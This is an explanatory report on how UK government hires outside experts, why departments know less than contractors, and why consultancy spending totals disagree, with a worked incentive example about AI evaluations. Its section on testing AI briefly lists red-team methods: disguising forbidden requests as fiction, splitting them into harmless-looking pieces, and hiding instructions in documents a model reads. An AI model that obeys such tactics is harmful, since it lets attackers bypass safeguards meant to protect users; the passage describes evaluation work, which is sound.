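# What governments know about the outside experts they hire, and how reporting duties could fill the gaps

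## Who hires outside experts for government, and who needs to know about them

Governments rarely employ everyone whose knowledge they need. They pay management consultants to reorganise agencies, engineers and financiers to advise on power stations, lawyers to give opinions and, increasingly, specialists in artificial intelligence (AI) to test the systems that officials want to use or regulate. An expert contractor here means an outside firm or person that a public body pays for specialist knowledge. The United Kingdom's public sector spends more than £400 billion a year on goods and services, according to the Government Commercial Function (2026), a network of about 6,000 people who buy on the state's behalf. Only a small part of that goes to consultants. The National Audit Office's *Lessons learned* (2025) reproduces a Treasury estimate that central government spent about £1.36 billion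 on them in 2022–23, though other estimates of the same spending are much higher.

In every such purchase, a principal delegates work to an agent, who does it on the principal's behalf. Most public bodies are both principals and agents. A department is an agent of parliament, which votes it money, and a principal to the firms it hires. An information gap exists when the agent knows something that the principal needs to know but does not. If a contract has several levels of principal above it, there can be a gap at each level.

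### One contract, from the firm to parliament

In 2026 the Cabinet Office, the ministry that coordinates the British civil service, hired the firm Guidehouse Europe to help with a reform programme called Future Civil Service. Markson (2026), in *Cabinet Office signs up ‘AI-led’ professional services firm*, reports that the contract is worth £1.7 million, runs from 3 July to 26 October, and contains little detail.

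The firm is at the bottom of the chain. Its managers know who is doing the work, for how many hours and with how much care. To decide whom to assign, they need a clear account of what the client wants and access to the officials who can explain it. Consultants told the National Audit Office, which audits government for parliament, that they do not always get either.

The contract manager deals with the firm from day to day, and decides whether the work is good enough to accept and pay for and whether to extend the contract. To do this, the manager needs agreed deliverables and some way to judge them. The Cabinet Office wants all contract managers to be trained and to hold an accreditation that matches the importance of the contract, according to the law firm DWF's *New contract management playbook published by the Cabinet Office*. Requiring more reports is not a simple solution for a manager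 who feels ill-informed. Firms complained to the auditors that heavy reporting takes time away from the job itself, and that a badly chosen performance indicator leads consultants to work towards the indicator.

The department's senior officials and ministers, who rank above the contract manager, decide whether to buy. They need to know whether their own staff could do the work, what it would cost, and whether the department has paid for the same skill before. If it has, hiring someone permanently may be cheaper. Since late 2024, a department's top official has had to approve consultancy that costs at least £100,000 or lasts at least three months, and a minister has had to approve it if it costs at least £600,000 or lasts at least nine months. The £1.7 million Guidehouse contract is above the ministerial threshold on price alone, if the Cabinet Office counts it as consultancy.

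Two central ministries oversee the departments. The Cabinet Office sets the definitions and the buying rules, and the Treasury controls the money. In Guidehouse's case, the Cabinet Office is both customer and overseer. Cabinet Office officials examine individual contracts only above £20 million. Their larger task is to judge whether the government is meeting its target of halving consultancy spending, which requires figures from every department, sorted in the same way. Without these, a department could appear to save money by moving a cost from consultancy to another category, a risk the auditors had pointed out in earlier reports.

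At a hearing of Parliament's Public Accounts Committee on 15 December 2025, committee member Rupert Lowe asked Catherine Little, the Cabinet Office's most senior official, whether she could show what government spent with each consultancy firm (*Oral evidence*, 2025). She could do so for 39 strategic suppliers. She replied that departments were accountable for the rest and said of their figures, "I could ask for it if I wanted to."

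Parliament votes the money, and its Public Accounts Committee questions officials on how they spent it, with help from the National Audit Office. To decide whom to question and about what, members need to know what a department bought and whether it was worth the price. Their regular source is each department's annual report and accounts, which includes a statement of the top official's responsibilities and a certificate from the auditor. The Cabinet Office's *Annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) went to the House of Commons in September 2026 and covers the year to 31 March. The Guidehouse contract began three months after that year ended. If the next report follows the same timetable, members will see the contract's cost in September 2027, as part of a departmental total, about eleven months after the work has ended.

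Several kinds of information matter along this chain: spending, staffing (how many people did the work, and their skill levels), the terms of the contract, and the quality of the result. Spending is the easiest to report up the chain, because every department keeps accounts. Quality is the hardest, because the firm and the contract manager may be the only people who have looked closely at the work.

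### Four categories of outside help

The figures that do get passed on depend on how officials label each contract. The Cabinet Office distinguishes four categories. According to the National Audit Office's 2025 description, it tells them apart by what the outsider supplies and where the outsider stands in relation to the organisation.

| Category | What the outsider supplies | Limited in time? | Inside the organisation's structure? | Part of its routine work? | Example |
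|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | Advice, or advice on putting a solution into effect | Yes | No | No | Advice on a digital transformation |
| Professional services | Services that are not mostly advice | Yes | No | Yes | Routine legal work |
| Managed services | All or part of a business process | No | No | Yes | IT support |
| Contingent labour | Temporary workers | No | Yes | Yes | Agency staff who cover a shortage |

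Contingent labour is the easiest to recognise, because the worker joins the client's own structure. A managed service also has no natural end, but the supplier runs it with its own people. Consultancy and professional services are harder to tell apart, because the same firm may send the same people for both. The distinction depends on whether they are mainly giving advice and whether the task is routine.

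The Cabinet Office explained the difference between consultancy and professional services in more detail in *Consultancy and professional services (C&PS) spend control*, the guidance for an approval procedure that it ended on 1 February 2023. Under that guidance, consultants filled a gap in knowledge and were paid for a defined output, even if the fee depended on the time taken. Advice counted as a professional service when it was part of a formal report that the client needed for its routine business, such as a legal opinion or a technical report. Managed services could also be a kind of professional service, and officials unsure whether they had bought a managed service or outsourced a whole business process could use price to decide, with £10 million as the dividing line.

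Other official texts define consultancy differently. *The Consultancy Playbook* (2022), the government's guide to hiring consultants, says consultancy can extend to "more technical, sector-specific expertise". The Scottish Government's *Procurement* guidance treats consultancy as one type of professional service. The Cabinet Office said in July 2025 that it was revising its definitions.

Officials also choose how to place a contract. A framework agreement sets standing terms with a list of approved suppliers, and buyers then place individual contracts, known as call-offs, under those terms. A direct award gives a contract to one supplier without competition, which the rules allow only in limited circumstances such as extreme urgency. The Crown Commercial Service, the agency that runs the main frameworks, published the order form for one call-off, *Provision of Project Management Services*,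 under which Acuity Business Solutions supplied project managers to the Cabinet Office for work on two public pension schemes. The agency's planning notice for its next framework, *Consultancy and Professional Services* (2025), gives a value of £5 billion before tax.

### Reasons and risks

Departments hire outside experts when they lack a skill, need it only for a few months, or want the opinion of someone who does not work there. Officials told the National Audit Office that pay limits and intermittent hiring restrictions make specialists hard to recruit and keep. The Health and Safety Executive, for example, used consultants to help design and set up a new building safety regulator because it had neither the people nor the skills. The Ministry of Defence reported a return of 70 to 1 on one consultancy engagement and £532 million in savings from another. These are the ministry's own figures,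 and they count savings that the consultants identified, which may not all have been achieved.

Consultants often cost more than civil servants with the same skill. A department that repeatedly hires them for the same task may never learn to do it, and officials who leave the handover of knowledge to the last week of a contract tend to skip it. Limits on staff numbers also encourage departments to hire consultants, who do not count as civil servants. The Cabinet Office opened an in-house consulting unit, the Government Consulting Hub, in 2021 and closed it in January 2023 to reduce headcount. Little told the Public Accounts Committee that the hub had saved about £4 million compared with the price of outside consultants.

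The most quoted evidence that consultants are worth having is a National Audit Office survey from July and August 2025. It drew 50 responses, and about 41 of the 48 officials who answered the question (86%) called consultants' contribution valuable (40% "extremely" and 46% "somewhat"). The Cabinet Office sent the questionnaire to departments and asked them to pass it to commercial teams or to whoever hired consultants. Three quarters of respondents worked in commercial roles, and ten of the 50 came from the Ministry of Defence.

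The survey respondents are a small group of buyers giving their opinions of what they buy. In *How can government get the best value from using consultants?*, Jones (2025), the National Audit Office director responsible for the study, writes that the survey shows consultants making "a positive impact when used the right way". This overstates the result, because nobody in the survey measured an impact. The answers on buying habits are probably more reliable, because they concern what officials do. Of the 43 respondents who answered about Crown Commercial Service frameworks, 39 used them, and 25 of the 39 who answered about direct awards had made them.

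### Testing AI from outside

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how safely it behaves. The evaluator starts with a question, such as whether a model could help an amateur break into a computer network, or whether a chatbot gives claimants correct advice about benefits. The evaluator then assembles relevant tasks, runs the model on them (usually many times, since its answers vary), scores the results and writes them up along with the test conditions. The conditions matter because the same model may score quite differently with more time, better tools or different instructions.

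A red-teamer is an evaluator who acts as an opponent and tries to make the model or its safeguards fail. They might present a forbidden request as fiction, split it into harmless-looking pieces, or hide instructions in a document that the model will read. Red-teamers record which attacks worked and, ideally, how much effort went into those that failed.

The usual reasons for hiring outside experts apply strongly to this work, which calls for people who understand AI models and often a second field too, such as computer security or biology. A department about to adopt a single system may need them for only a few weeks. In the survey, 20 of 44 officials said their organisation frequently used consultants for specialised technical or scientific expertise, the highest count for any purpose listed. Policy also leaves room for some of this hiring, even as ministers try to bring work back in-house.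 From April 2027 departments must apply a public interest test before they outsource a service worth more than £1 million, but Computer Weekly's *UK government publishes guidelines to ‘end era of outsourcing’* reports an exemption for technical analysis that is "once-off or highly infrequent". That wording would seem to cover a single test of one model but not tests of every new version.

Neither the Cabinet Office's old guidance nor the auditors' table of categories includes AI testing among its examples, so an evaluation has to be classified by the criteria for each category, and it could fall into any of the four. If a welfare ministry asks a firm to test a chatbot and advise whether to adopt it, the contract is consultancy, because the firm is giving advice for a limited time outside the ministry's routine business. If a public body whose daily business is testing models buys the same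 test, the contract looks like professional services, because the resulting technical report feeds into the body's routine work. A supplier that runs a permanent testing operation for a department is providing a managed service, and a red-teamer who works with the department's own security team at a daily rate is contingent labour.

The label affects how easily the committee can see the spending. HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes*, replying to the committee's report of March 2026, say that departments publish their spending on consultancy and contingent labour in their annual reports. For professional services, the Cabinet Office had to ask each department for three years of figures. The committee received them in an annex to a letter dated 31 July 2026 and published on 3 September, according to the inquiry's list of correspondence, UK Parliament's *Government's use of external consultants*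 (2025). The welfare ministry's chatbot test would therefore count towards a total that members see every year, while the same test by the same firm for the testing body would count towards one they had to request.

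## Why a government knows less than the experts it hires

After testing the chatbot for the welfare ministry, the firm knows how careful its tests were, but the ministry does not, even if it has entered the contract in the right category. Economists have written formal models of such information gaps since the 1970s. The models differ mainly in whether the gap opens before the ministry picks a firm, while the firm is working, or after the firm hands in its report.

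### Hidden quality before hiring

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, explained the first kind with used cars ("lemons" are bad ones). Owners know how good their cars are and buyers do not, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. Owners of good cars then prefer to keep them, so the average car on sale gets worse and buyers offer less.

His numerical case shows how far this can go. Suppose that cars are worth between 0 and 2 to their owners, spread evenly across that range, and that every car is worth one and a half times as much to a buyer. At a price of 1, only owners whose cars are worth 1 or less to them will sell. The average car for sale is therefore worth 0.5 to its owner and 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody will pay 1 for it. The same happens at any other price, because the average car for sale is worth at most three quarters of the price to a buyer. No cars are sold, even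 though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

Akerlof applied the argument to medical insurance. As premiums rise, healthy people drop out and the remaining customers cost more to insure. He cited a 1956 survey in which 63% of Americans aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance, compared with 31% of those over 65. The figures fit his argument but do not prove it, because many Americans got insurance through an employer and lost it when they retired.

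A department that wants an AI model tested is like the used-car buyer in Akerlof's paper. Two firms send in similar proposals, and only the firms know whether they will assign experienced people. If the department offers a price that suits an average firm, the better one may not bid. Akerlof expected most markets to survive this problem, and he listed institutions that help, including guarantees, brand names and licences. Guarantees and brand names help less with evaluations than with cars, because a buyer has to notice a fault before claiming on a guarantee or dropping a brand, and faults in an evaluation are harder to notice. A framework agreement's list of approved suppliers is a little like a licence, but it covers the firm, not the people it sends.

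Lecture notes from MIT contrast Akerlof's result with the full disclosure principle, which is roughly its opposite. If sellers can prove their quality at no cost, the best ones will do so. Buyers then suspect everyone who stays silent, which gives the next best sellers a reason to prove their quality too, and so on down to the worst. On this reasoning, a department stays ignorant only if good firms cannot prove their quality, or can do so only at great expense. A trustworthy record of who worked on past contracts, and for how long, would give good firms evidence to show.

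### Hidden effort after hiring

After the department signs the contract, the firm decides how hard to work. Economists call it moral hazard when one party chooses an action that affects another, who cannot see it. *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmström, 1979) models a principal, such as the department, who sees only the result of an agent's work, which depends partly on effort and partly on luck. If pay depends on the result, the agent works harder but also bears the risk of bad luck. Holmström assumed that the agent dislikes risk and so wants higher average pay for bearing it. The best possible contract therefore leaves the two parties worse off than if the principal could see the agent's effort.

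Holmström then asked when a second piece of information would improve the contract. In his example, a repairman earns more the longer a machine runs before it breaks down. The machine can also fail because of a component he does not control. If the principal can find out which component failed, the best contract pays the repairman more for the same running time when the fault was not his. Getting a given amount of effort from him also becomes cheaper.

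The general rule needs three symbols: *x* for the result, *y* for the extra signal and *a* for the agent's effort. The signal is useless if the probability of seeing *x* and *y* together splits into two factors:

f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) × h(x, a)

If the joint probability of the result and the signal splits into two factors, with the signal only in the first and effort only in the second, anyone who already knows the result can learn nothing more about effort from the signal. If the probability does not split this way, Holmström called the signal informative, and he proved that some contract that uses it makes both parties better off. This holds however noisy the signal is, provided it costs nothing to collect.

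Under the rule, the ministry's staffing records are informative because careful testing usually takes more time or more senior people. A clean report backed by 200 hours of work means something different from one backed by 20. If the fee is fixed, the firm receives the same sum however carefully it tests, so the ministry can't learn anything about its effort from spending accounts, even accurate ones.

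Holmström's proof does not show how much a signal is worth, which matters when collecting it costs money. He pointed to cheaper options, such as collecting the extra information only after a bad result, or checking at random. If a check reveals effort exactly and the principal can impose very high penalties, even rare checks are enough.

The agent in that model has only one kind of effort. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multi-Task Principal-Agent Analyses*, gave the agent several tasks, some easier to measure than others. Pay that depends on a measured task draws effort away from the unmeasured ones, so the principal may do better with weak incentives or a fixed fee. A red-teamer paid for each attack attempted has more reason to try a hundred variations on a known trick than to spend a week on a new one. Hours worked have a similar weakness, since a bored person and an absorbed one can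 record the same hours. The staffing record is still worth having, because the department can always ignore it. But the more money depends on the record, the more a firm gains by managing its hours instead of its testing. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) described moving from models of pay for performance to a broader view, in which firms also rely heavily on non-financial instruments. For a department, these could include naming the people who must do the work, or having an official sit in on the tests.

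### Services that the buyer cannot judge afterwards

The buyer of a used car learns its quality by driving it, but the buyer of expert advice may never learn whether the advice was good. Economists call a good or service a credence good when the seller knows better than the buyer what quality the buyer needs. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) distinguishes three ways an expert can exploit this. Undertreatment is providing a cheap service to someone who needs the expensive one, overtreatment is the reverse, and overcharging is providing the cheap service but billing for the expensive one.

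In a Swiss study, ordinary people were a third more likely than doctors and their families to have one of seven major operations. This is consistent with overtreatment, though doctors' families may also differ from other patients in their health or in what they ask for.

In their model, an expert diagnoses a problem that may be minor or serious and then treats it. The outcome depends mostly on two conditions. Liability means the expert cannot get away with a cheap treatment that fails to solve the problem, and verifiability means the buyer can prove which treatment the expert supplied. Either condition is enough to keep experts honest if buyers are alike and stay with the expert who made the diagnosis. Where buyers can verify the treatment, experts set prices that earn the same profit on both treatments, so they have no reason to recommend the wrong one. Where experts are liable, they charge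 one price for both, because buyers expect them to bill for the more expensive one anyway. With neither condition, the expert always supplies the cheap treatment and charges for the expensive one.

Liability is hard to arrange for AI evaluations. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's basic model, a motorist who needed a new engine but got only an oil change soon notices that the car does not run. A ministry with a clean report on a faulty chatbot may not notice the fault for years if it shows up as occasional wrong answers that nobody traces back to the test. Even when the fault is discovered, it does not prove that the evaluator was careless, because careful evaluators also miss some flaws. That leaves verifiability, which for an evaluation means evidence of the work done.

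### A worked example

Suppose a department wants to know whether a model has a certain flaw, and the probability that it does is 0.5. An evaluator can spend £10,000 on careful testing, which finds an existing flaw with probability 0.8, or £2,000 on cursory testing, which finds one with probability 0.3. Neither method produces false alarms. These figures are invented, but the reasoning does not depend on their exact size.

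Suppose 50 of 100 such models have the flaw. Careful testing finds 40 of the 50 and misses 10. The evaluator then writes 60 clean reports, 10 of them on flawed models, so a model with a clean report has a 10/60, or about 17%, chance of having the flaw. Cursory testing finds 15 and misses 35, so 35 of the 85 clean reports are on flawed models and the chance is about 41%, though a clean report may read exactly the same in both cases.

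Careful testing costs £8,000 more and raises the chance that a flaw exists and is found from 0.15 to 0.4. The extra cost is therefore £8,000 / 0.25 = £32,000 for each additional flaw found. The department should want careful testing if a missed flaw would cost it more than that.

Suppose the department pays a fixed fee of £10,000 whatever the report contains. A careful evaluator makes no profit and a cursory one makes £8,000, so the fee encourages cursory testing. Raising the fee does not help, because it adds the same amount to both profits.

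**Payment only for a flaw.** Now suppose the department pays a sum B if the evaluator finds a flaw and nothing otherwise. A careful evaluator expects 0.4B − £10,000, and a cursory one expects 0.15B − £2,000. Careful testing is at least as profitable if 0.25B is at least £8,000, so B must be at least £32,000. It must also cover the evaluator's costs, which requires only that 0.4B reach £10,000, or B £25,000. The larger figure decides. With B at £32,000 the department pays 0.4 × £32,000 = £12,800 on average, and the evaluator keeps an expected profit of £2,800. (At exactly £32,000 the two methods are equally profitable. Assume that the evaluator then chooses the careful one, or add a pound.)

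The £2,800 arises because pay cannot fall below zero. If the evaluator paid a £2,800 deposit that it could lose, the department could recover the profit and still have careful testing. Harris and Raviv (1979) showed more generally that a principal gains nothing by monitoring an agent who does not mind risk. This reasoning does not apply to a small firm that cannot afford to lose money on a contract or does not want to gamble.

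Suppose the evaluator must record who did the work and for how long. If the testing was cursory, the record reveals this with probability q, and the evaluator loses the whole fee F. A careful evaluator is never wrongly exposed, so it earns F − £10,000 for certain. A cursory one expects to earn (1 − q)F − £2,000. Careful testing is at least as profitable if qF is at least £8,000, so the fee must be at least £8,000/q. It must also be at least £10,000, or the evaluator will turn the job down. The department therefore pays the larger of £10,000 and £8,000/q.

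Using a record costs the same as paying a bonus only for a flaw when £8,000/q = £12,800, which gives q = 0.625. A record that exposes cursory work more often than that is cheaper than the bonus. At q = 0.8 the fee reaches its minimum of £10,000, so the record can save at most £2,800 per contract. A department that spends more than this on collecting and checking the record would do better to pay the bonus.

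A record with q below 0.625 still has some value if the department uses it alongside the bonus, as Holmström's rule would suggest. Suppose q is 0.2, and the department pays B only if the evaluator finds a flaw and the record does not expose cursory work. The careful evaluator still expects 0.4B − £10,000. The cursory one now expects 0.15 × 0.8 × B − £2,000, if exposure does not depend on whether the testing found anything. The difference between 0.4B and 0.12B must cover the £8,000 extra cost of careful work, so B must be at least £28,571. The average payment falls from £12,800 to about £11,429.

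| Contract | Payment | Department's average cost | Evaluator's expected profit | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fee | £10,000 | £10,000 | £8,000 | Cursory |
| Only for a flaw | £32,000 | £12,800 | £2,800 | Careful |
| Fee with record, q = 0.5 | £16,000 | £16,000 | £6,000 | Careful |
| Fee with record, q = 0.625 | £12,800 | £12,800 | £2,800 | Careful |
| Fee with record, q = 0.8 | £10,000 | £10,000 | £0 | Careful |
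| Only for a flaw, with record, q = 0.2 | £28,571 | £11,429 | £1,429 | Careful |

A penalty on top of the lost fee would make even a weak record effective. With a fee of £10,000 and q at 0.1, a further fine of £70,000 is enough, since 0.1 × £80,000 = £8,000. But records contain mistakes, and few small firms would accept a contract under which one wrong entry could cost them £80,000.

### What the example leaves out

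Evaluators also care about their reputations. The blog Anti-Dismal (2016) quotes the economist Kevin Bryan on another of Holmström's arguments, that people on a fixed wage may work hard anyway to show the market that they are good. This incentive removes the problem completely only under certain conditions. For evaluators, it is weakest when the report stays unpublished, because other clients then can't judge the work.

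Repeat business works like a larger penalty, because a cursory evaluator risks losing future profits as well as the fee. With a fee of £10,000 and q at 0.2, future profits of £30,000 would be enough to make careful testing worthwhile. But contracts that only cover the cost of careful testing bring in no profit, so a careful evaluator would lose nothing if they ended. The £30,000 would have to come from other clients, or from a department that pays more than it needs to. The hope of being rehired can also do harm, because an official who is keen to launch the chatbot may prefer an evaluator who finds little.

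Professional norms reduce how much a government must pay for careful testing. Some people dislike doing a job badly, and an evaluator who would give up £8,000 to avoid it will test carefully for a fixed fee. When pay depends on finding a flaw, a much weaker norm is enough. A payment of £25,000 for finding a flaw just covers the cost of careful testing on average, while a cursory evaluator makes only £1,750. Anyone who would give up more than £1,750 to avoid doing a bad job will therefore test carefully, and the average cost falls from £12,800 to £10,000.

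For the bonus, the example's most serious omission is invented findings. The example rules out false alarms, but an evaluator who does no testing could make up a flaw and collect £32,000. The department would have to reproduce every reported flaw before paying, and decide whether a real but trivial one counts. A careful evaluator reports a flaw in 40% of cases, so if each check cost £2,000, checking would add £800 to the average cost. The fee with a staffing record rewards invented hours rather than invented flaws, and q will fall as firms learn which entries pass.

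### Why a department may prefer a low or vague figure

The example has one principal and one agent, but a real contract has several levels above the firm. In the working paper *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, Tirole (1985) modelled a chain in which a supervisor stands between the principal and the agent. The supervisor sometimes obtains evidence that the agent would rather keep from the principal, and can hide it but not forge it. The supervisor and the agent may collude, which can greatly reduce both supervision and the flow of information upwards. To prevent this, the principal has to make an honest report worth at least as much to the supervisor as the agent would give for silence.

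In the worked example with a fixed fee, an evaluator who does cursory work gains up to £8,000 if no one reports it. A contract manager who notices the poor work may keep quiet without a bribe, just to get a clean report on time and launch on schedule. Reporting the problem would mean a delay, an argument with the supplier and perhaps an awkward question about who chose the firm.

The same reasoning applies one level up, with the department as supervisor and the Treasury, the Cabinet Office or Parliament as principal. Here the information is often about how much the department spends on outsiders rather than about quality. The target of halving consultancy spending gives a department a reason to want a low figure. If it gets one by moving a contract to another category, the firm is paid the same and has no reason to object, so the department does not have to offer it anything.

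A vague figure, or none, can serve the department just as well. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, added to Tirole's model the possibility that the agent pays the supervisor in advance not to monitor, so that the supervisor has no evidence to hide. Similarly, a department that does not ask its contractors for staff hours cannot be accused of concealing them. Bac and Kucuksenel found that the principal can ignore this kind of collusion when supervision is likely to produce information cheaply. Hours that a firm already logs for its invoices seem to meet that condition. The quality of an AI evaluation probably does not, because judging it takes a second expert.

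None of this shows that any particular department hides its spending. Gaps would appear even if everyone were willing to report, because collecting figures takes staff time, definitions are unclear, and busy officials make mistakes. But honest mistakes should overstate consultancy spending about as often as they understate it, while a preference for low figures would make most of the errors understatements.

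## How spending on consultants is counted, and why the totals disagree

It is hard to check whether British departments understate their spending on consultants, because the national total depends on who calculates it. At least four organisations or systems produce a total, and in recent years the highest has exceeded the lowest by about £1 billion.

### One invoice and four totals

Suppose the firm that tested the welfare ministry's chatbot sends an invoice for £60,000. Someone in the ministry pays it and records it under a spending category, such as consultancy or professional services. Each month the ministry uploads its spending by category to the Treasury's Online System for Central Accounting and Reporting (OSCAR). After the financial year ends in March, finance staff start from the OSCAR figures, check the categories again and publish a consultancy total in the ministry's annual report.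 The Treasury also uses OSCAR data to compile the Whole of Government Accounts, which cover the entire public sector.

Because the invoice is for more than £25,000, the ministry also includes it in a monthly list on the government's website. Oxygen Finance, a private company, collects these lists and sorts the payments into its own categories, seven of which count as consultancy. The Crown Commercial Service uses Jaggaer Spend Analytics, software that draws on data from the government's internal purchasing systems and has ten consultancy categories. If the ministry codes the chatbot test as professional services, the £60,000 will be missing from both official totals but may still appear in Oxygen's and Jaggaer's.

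The National Audit Office compared the four sources for central government over six years. The amounts are in billions of pounds, not adjusted for inflation, and the last column is calculated from the others.

| Source | 2017–18 | 2018–19 | 2019–20 | 2020–21 | 2021–22 | 2022–23 | Change over the period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual reports | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.26 | 1.50 | 1.34 | +43% |
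| OSCAR | 1.33 | 1.48 | 1.57 | 1.61 | 1.57 | 1.36 | +2% |
| Oxygen Finance | 1.49 | 1.53 | 1.48 | 1.91 | 2.26 | 1.68 | +13% |
| Jaggaer | 1.40 | 1.59 | 1.87 | 2.11 | 2.61 | 2.23 | +59% |

All four totals fell in 2022–23, but they mostly disagree about earlier years. In 2021–22 the OSCAR total fell slightly while the other three rose by 18% to 24%. Over the whole period, consultancy spending either barely changed or rose by more than half, depending on the total used. The 2% rise in the OSCAR total is a fall after adjusting for inflation.

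Officials also disagree about which total is closest to the truth. At a Public Accounts Committee hearing in December 2025, Catherine Little said that the annual reports were the most accurate source and that she did not think spending was significantly higher than £1.3 billion on the government's definitions. The Crown Commercial Service, then an agency of her own department, told the auditors that actual spending may lie between the Oxygen and Jaggaer figures. For 2022–23 that would be between £1.68 billion and £2.23 billion, or 25% to 66% more than the total in the annual reports. The Management Consultancies Association, an industry body, estimates that its sector earned £5.3 billion in fees from the public sector in 2023 and £4.6 billion in 2024, but that includes fees from local authorities.

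### Why the totals differ

The totals disagree partly because officials and departments define consultancy differently. Rebecca Molyneux, the Treasury official who oversees consultancy spending, told the Public Accounts Committee that all departments should use the definition in the Treasury's Financial Reporting Manual. Andrew Forzani, the Government Chief Commercial Officer, said at the same hearing that the standard definition was the one in the Consultancy Playbook. Departments told the auditors that they used various definitions, and some said that a change of definition had made their reported spending rise from one year to the next.

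The private platforms use broader or different categories. Molyneux said that Tussell, another data company, relies on the industry codes that firms give when they register, so all the work of a registered management consultancy may count as consultancy. One platform in the auditors' comparison put 20% of the 2022–23 total under property consultancy, but much property work, such as a routine valuation, would probably count as a professional service rather than consultancy under the Cabinet Office's definitions. On another platform, 15% of the spending had no specific category.

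A single contract may also cover several kinds of work, as when a firm advises on a system, builds it and then supplies staff to run it. The Home Office told the auditors that its most valuable consultancy engagement was a £51 million mobile communications programme, which includes services that are not traditionally consultancy. The finance team has to divide the payments between categories or put them all in one. Either choice can distort the total, and a few large contracts can noticeably change a department's figure.

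The totals also depend on which organisations are included. A department's "core" is the ministry itself, and its "group" includes its agencies and other public bodies. Only some annual reports give both figures. The auditors used group figures wherever they could. Neither OSCAR nor Oxygen separates core from group, and Jaggaer's data use the terms inconsistently. Agencies can spend significant sums on consultants, as the health department's former NHS Test and Trace service did. Some agencies also define consultancy differently from their parent department.

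No independent auditor fully checks the consultancy figure that the government has chosen to judge itself by. Molyneux described the annual reports as audited, and Little said she trusted the National Audit Office's checks. Siân Jones, who led the auditors' study, then told the committee that the figure appears in the front part of each annual report, which gets less audit assurance than the accounts at the back. Her office's report describes the figure as unaudited. Even a full audit of the accounts might not find a mislabelled contract, because moving £20 million from consultancy to professional services leaves a department's total spending unchanged.

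Little expected the Whole of Government Accounts for 2024–25 to settle whether the estimates were right. But auditors declined to give an opinion on the 2023–24 edition, for the second year running, because so much data was missing or unaudited. According to HM Treasury, 201 of the 657 bodies that should have sent data did not. Of these, 167 were English local authorities, so the consultancy figures for central government are probably more reliable than the accounts as a whole.

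Finally, people enter the wrong code. Molyneux said that many officials upload figures to OSCAR and that some may assume any payment to a well-known firm such as KPMG is for consultancy. In 2025 the Ministry of Defence uploaded a large contract mainly as consultancy, although most of the work was professional services. Labels can also change years later. London Loves Business' *Home Office sets aside £74.5m for suspected IR35 tax failures* reports that the Home Office reclassified some supplier contracts from outsourced services to the supply of labour. In its 2025–26 accounts, the department set aside £74.5 million for the employment taxes it may therefore owe. The accounts do not identify the contracts, so outsiders cannot tell whether any had counted as consultancy.

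The Ministry of Defence's mistake made consultancy spending look too high, which is not what a department that wanted a low figure would do. But the way the Treasury corrects such mistakes could bias the total downwards. Molyneux said her team asks departments each month, "Are you confident that this is all consultancy?" Asking this can catch professional services wrongly recorded as consultancy, but not consultancy wrongly recorded as professional services. The annual reports, which departments publish after further checks of their own, give a lower total than OSCAR in all six years. The gap was £580 million in 2019–20 but only £20 million in 2022–23.

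This pattern began long before the 2024 target to halve spending, so the target cannot have caused it. It could also reflect differences in which agencies the two sources cover. Molyneux said that forecasts for professional services and contingent labour were falling too, which suggested to her that departments were not simply moving consultancy into those categories. Forecasts are weaker evidence than records of payments, however, and recategorisation can make consultancy spending appear to fall. The Ministry of Defence's consultancy spending fell to £292 million in 2022–23, the lowest in the six years, and the National Audit Office listed this as an example of good practice. But the auditors added that the ministry had recategorised some of its consultancy spending during the period, which may account for part of the fall.

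### What contract values and payment lists add

Press reports often use another measure, the value of contracts that firms win. *Big Four scoop £1.5bn in government contracts despite Labour's pledge* (Ward-Brennan, 2026) reports that the four largest accountancy firms, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, had won more than £1.5 billion in public contracts by mid-October. That is more than all the consultancy spending recorded in central government's annual reports for 2022–23.

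The two figures are not comparable because a contract's value is often a ceiling that the buyer may never reach, and the payments may be spread over several years. Eastern Eye's *Why is the government spending £456m on consultants* describes a training contract under which KPMG can receive up to £319 million and EY up to £137 million between September 2026 and March 2028. The final cost depends on how much training departments order. Much of that work may not be consultancy, since Little told the committee that an existing training contract was only partly consultancy. The same article cites Tussell's total of £1.25 billion in contracts for the four firms up to that point in 2026, compared with £1.06 billion in all of 2025. If the 2026 total includes the training contract, that contract's ceiling makes up more than a third of it.

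The values of framework agreements are even further from actual spending. In September 2025 a planning notice on Find a Tender (2025), the government's website for procurement notices, gave an estimated value of £3.4 billion for the next consultancy framework. By January 2026, before the framework had any suppliers, the Crown Commercial Service had raised the estimate to £5 billion.

The monthly lists of larger payments record money the department has paid out, but they are awkward to use. In November 2026 Sir John Hayes, a Conservative MP, asked the Foreign Office how much it had spent with Serco, Capita and G4S in each of the last three years. In the reply, published in UK Parliament's *Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office* (2026), the minister gave no amounts and said only that the government publishes contract awards over £10,000 on its Contracts Finder website and departments'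 monthly spending over £25,000 on GOV.UK. Hayes would have to search 36 monthly lists for each supplier to answer his question.

The published lists can still leave out some spending. If the threshold applies to each payment, a firm that invoices £20,000 a month earns £240,000 a year without appearing in them. Departments can also hire through frameworks that private intermediaries run, and Government Commercial Function officials told the auditors that departments can use these to obscure which firm is doing the work. But small payments are unlikely to explain why the national totals differ. Oxygen works from the published lists, so its total should leave them out, yet it is higher than the annual reports' total every year.

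The lists show little about what the money bought. In April 2026 an MP asked about two entries in the Cabinet Office's list for February, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cabinet Office* (2026). One was a payment of £212,863 to Mediasense Communications, under the heading "Professional Services". The list was labelled "Cabinet Office Core", but the minister replied that the spending belonged to the Government Commercial Agency, which had taken over from the Crown Commercial Service earlier in the year. Anyone adding up the list to find the core ministry's spending would have wrongly included the agency's payments.

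### Central controls since 2010

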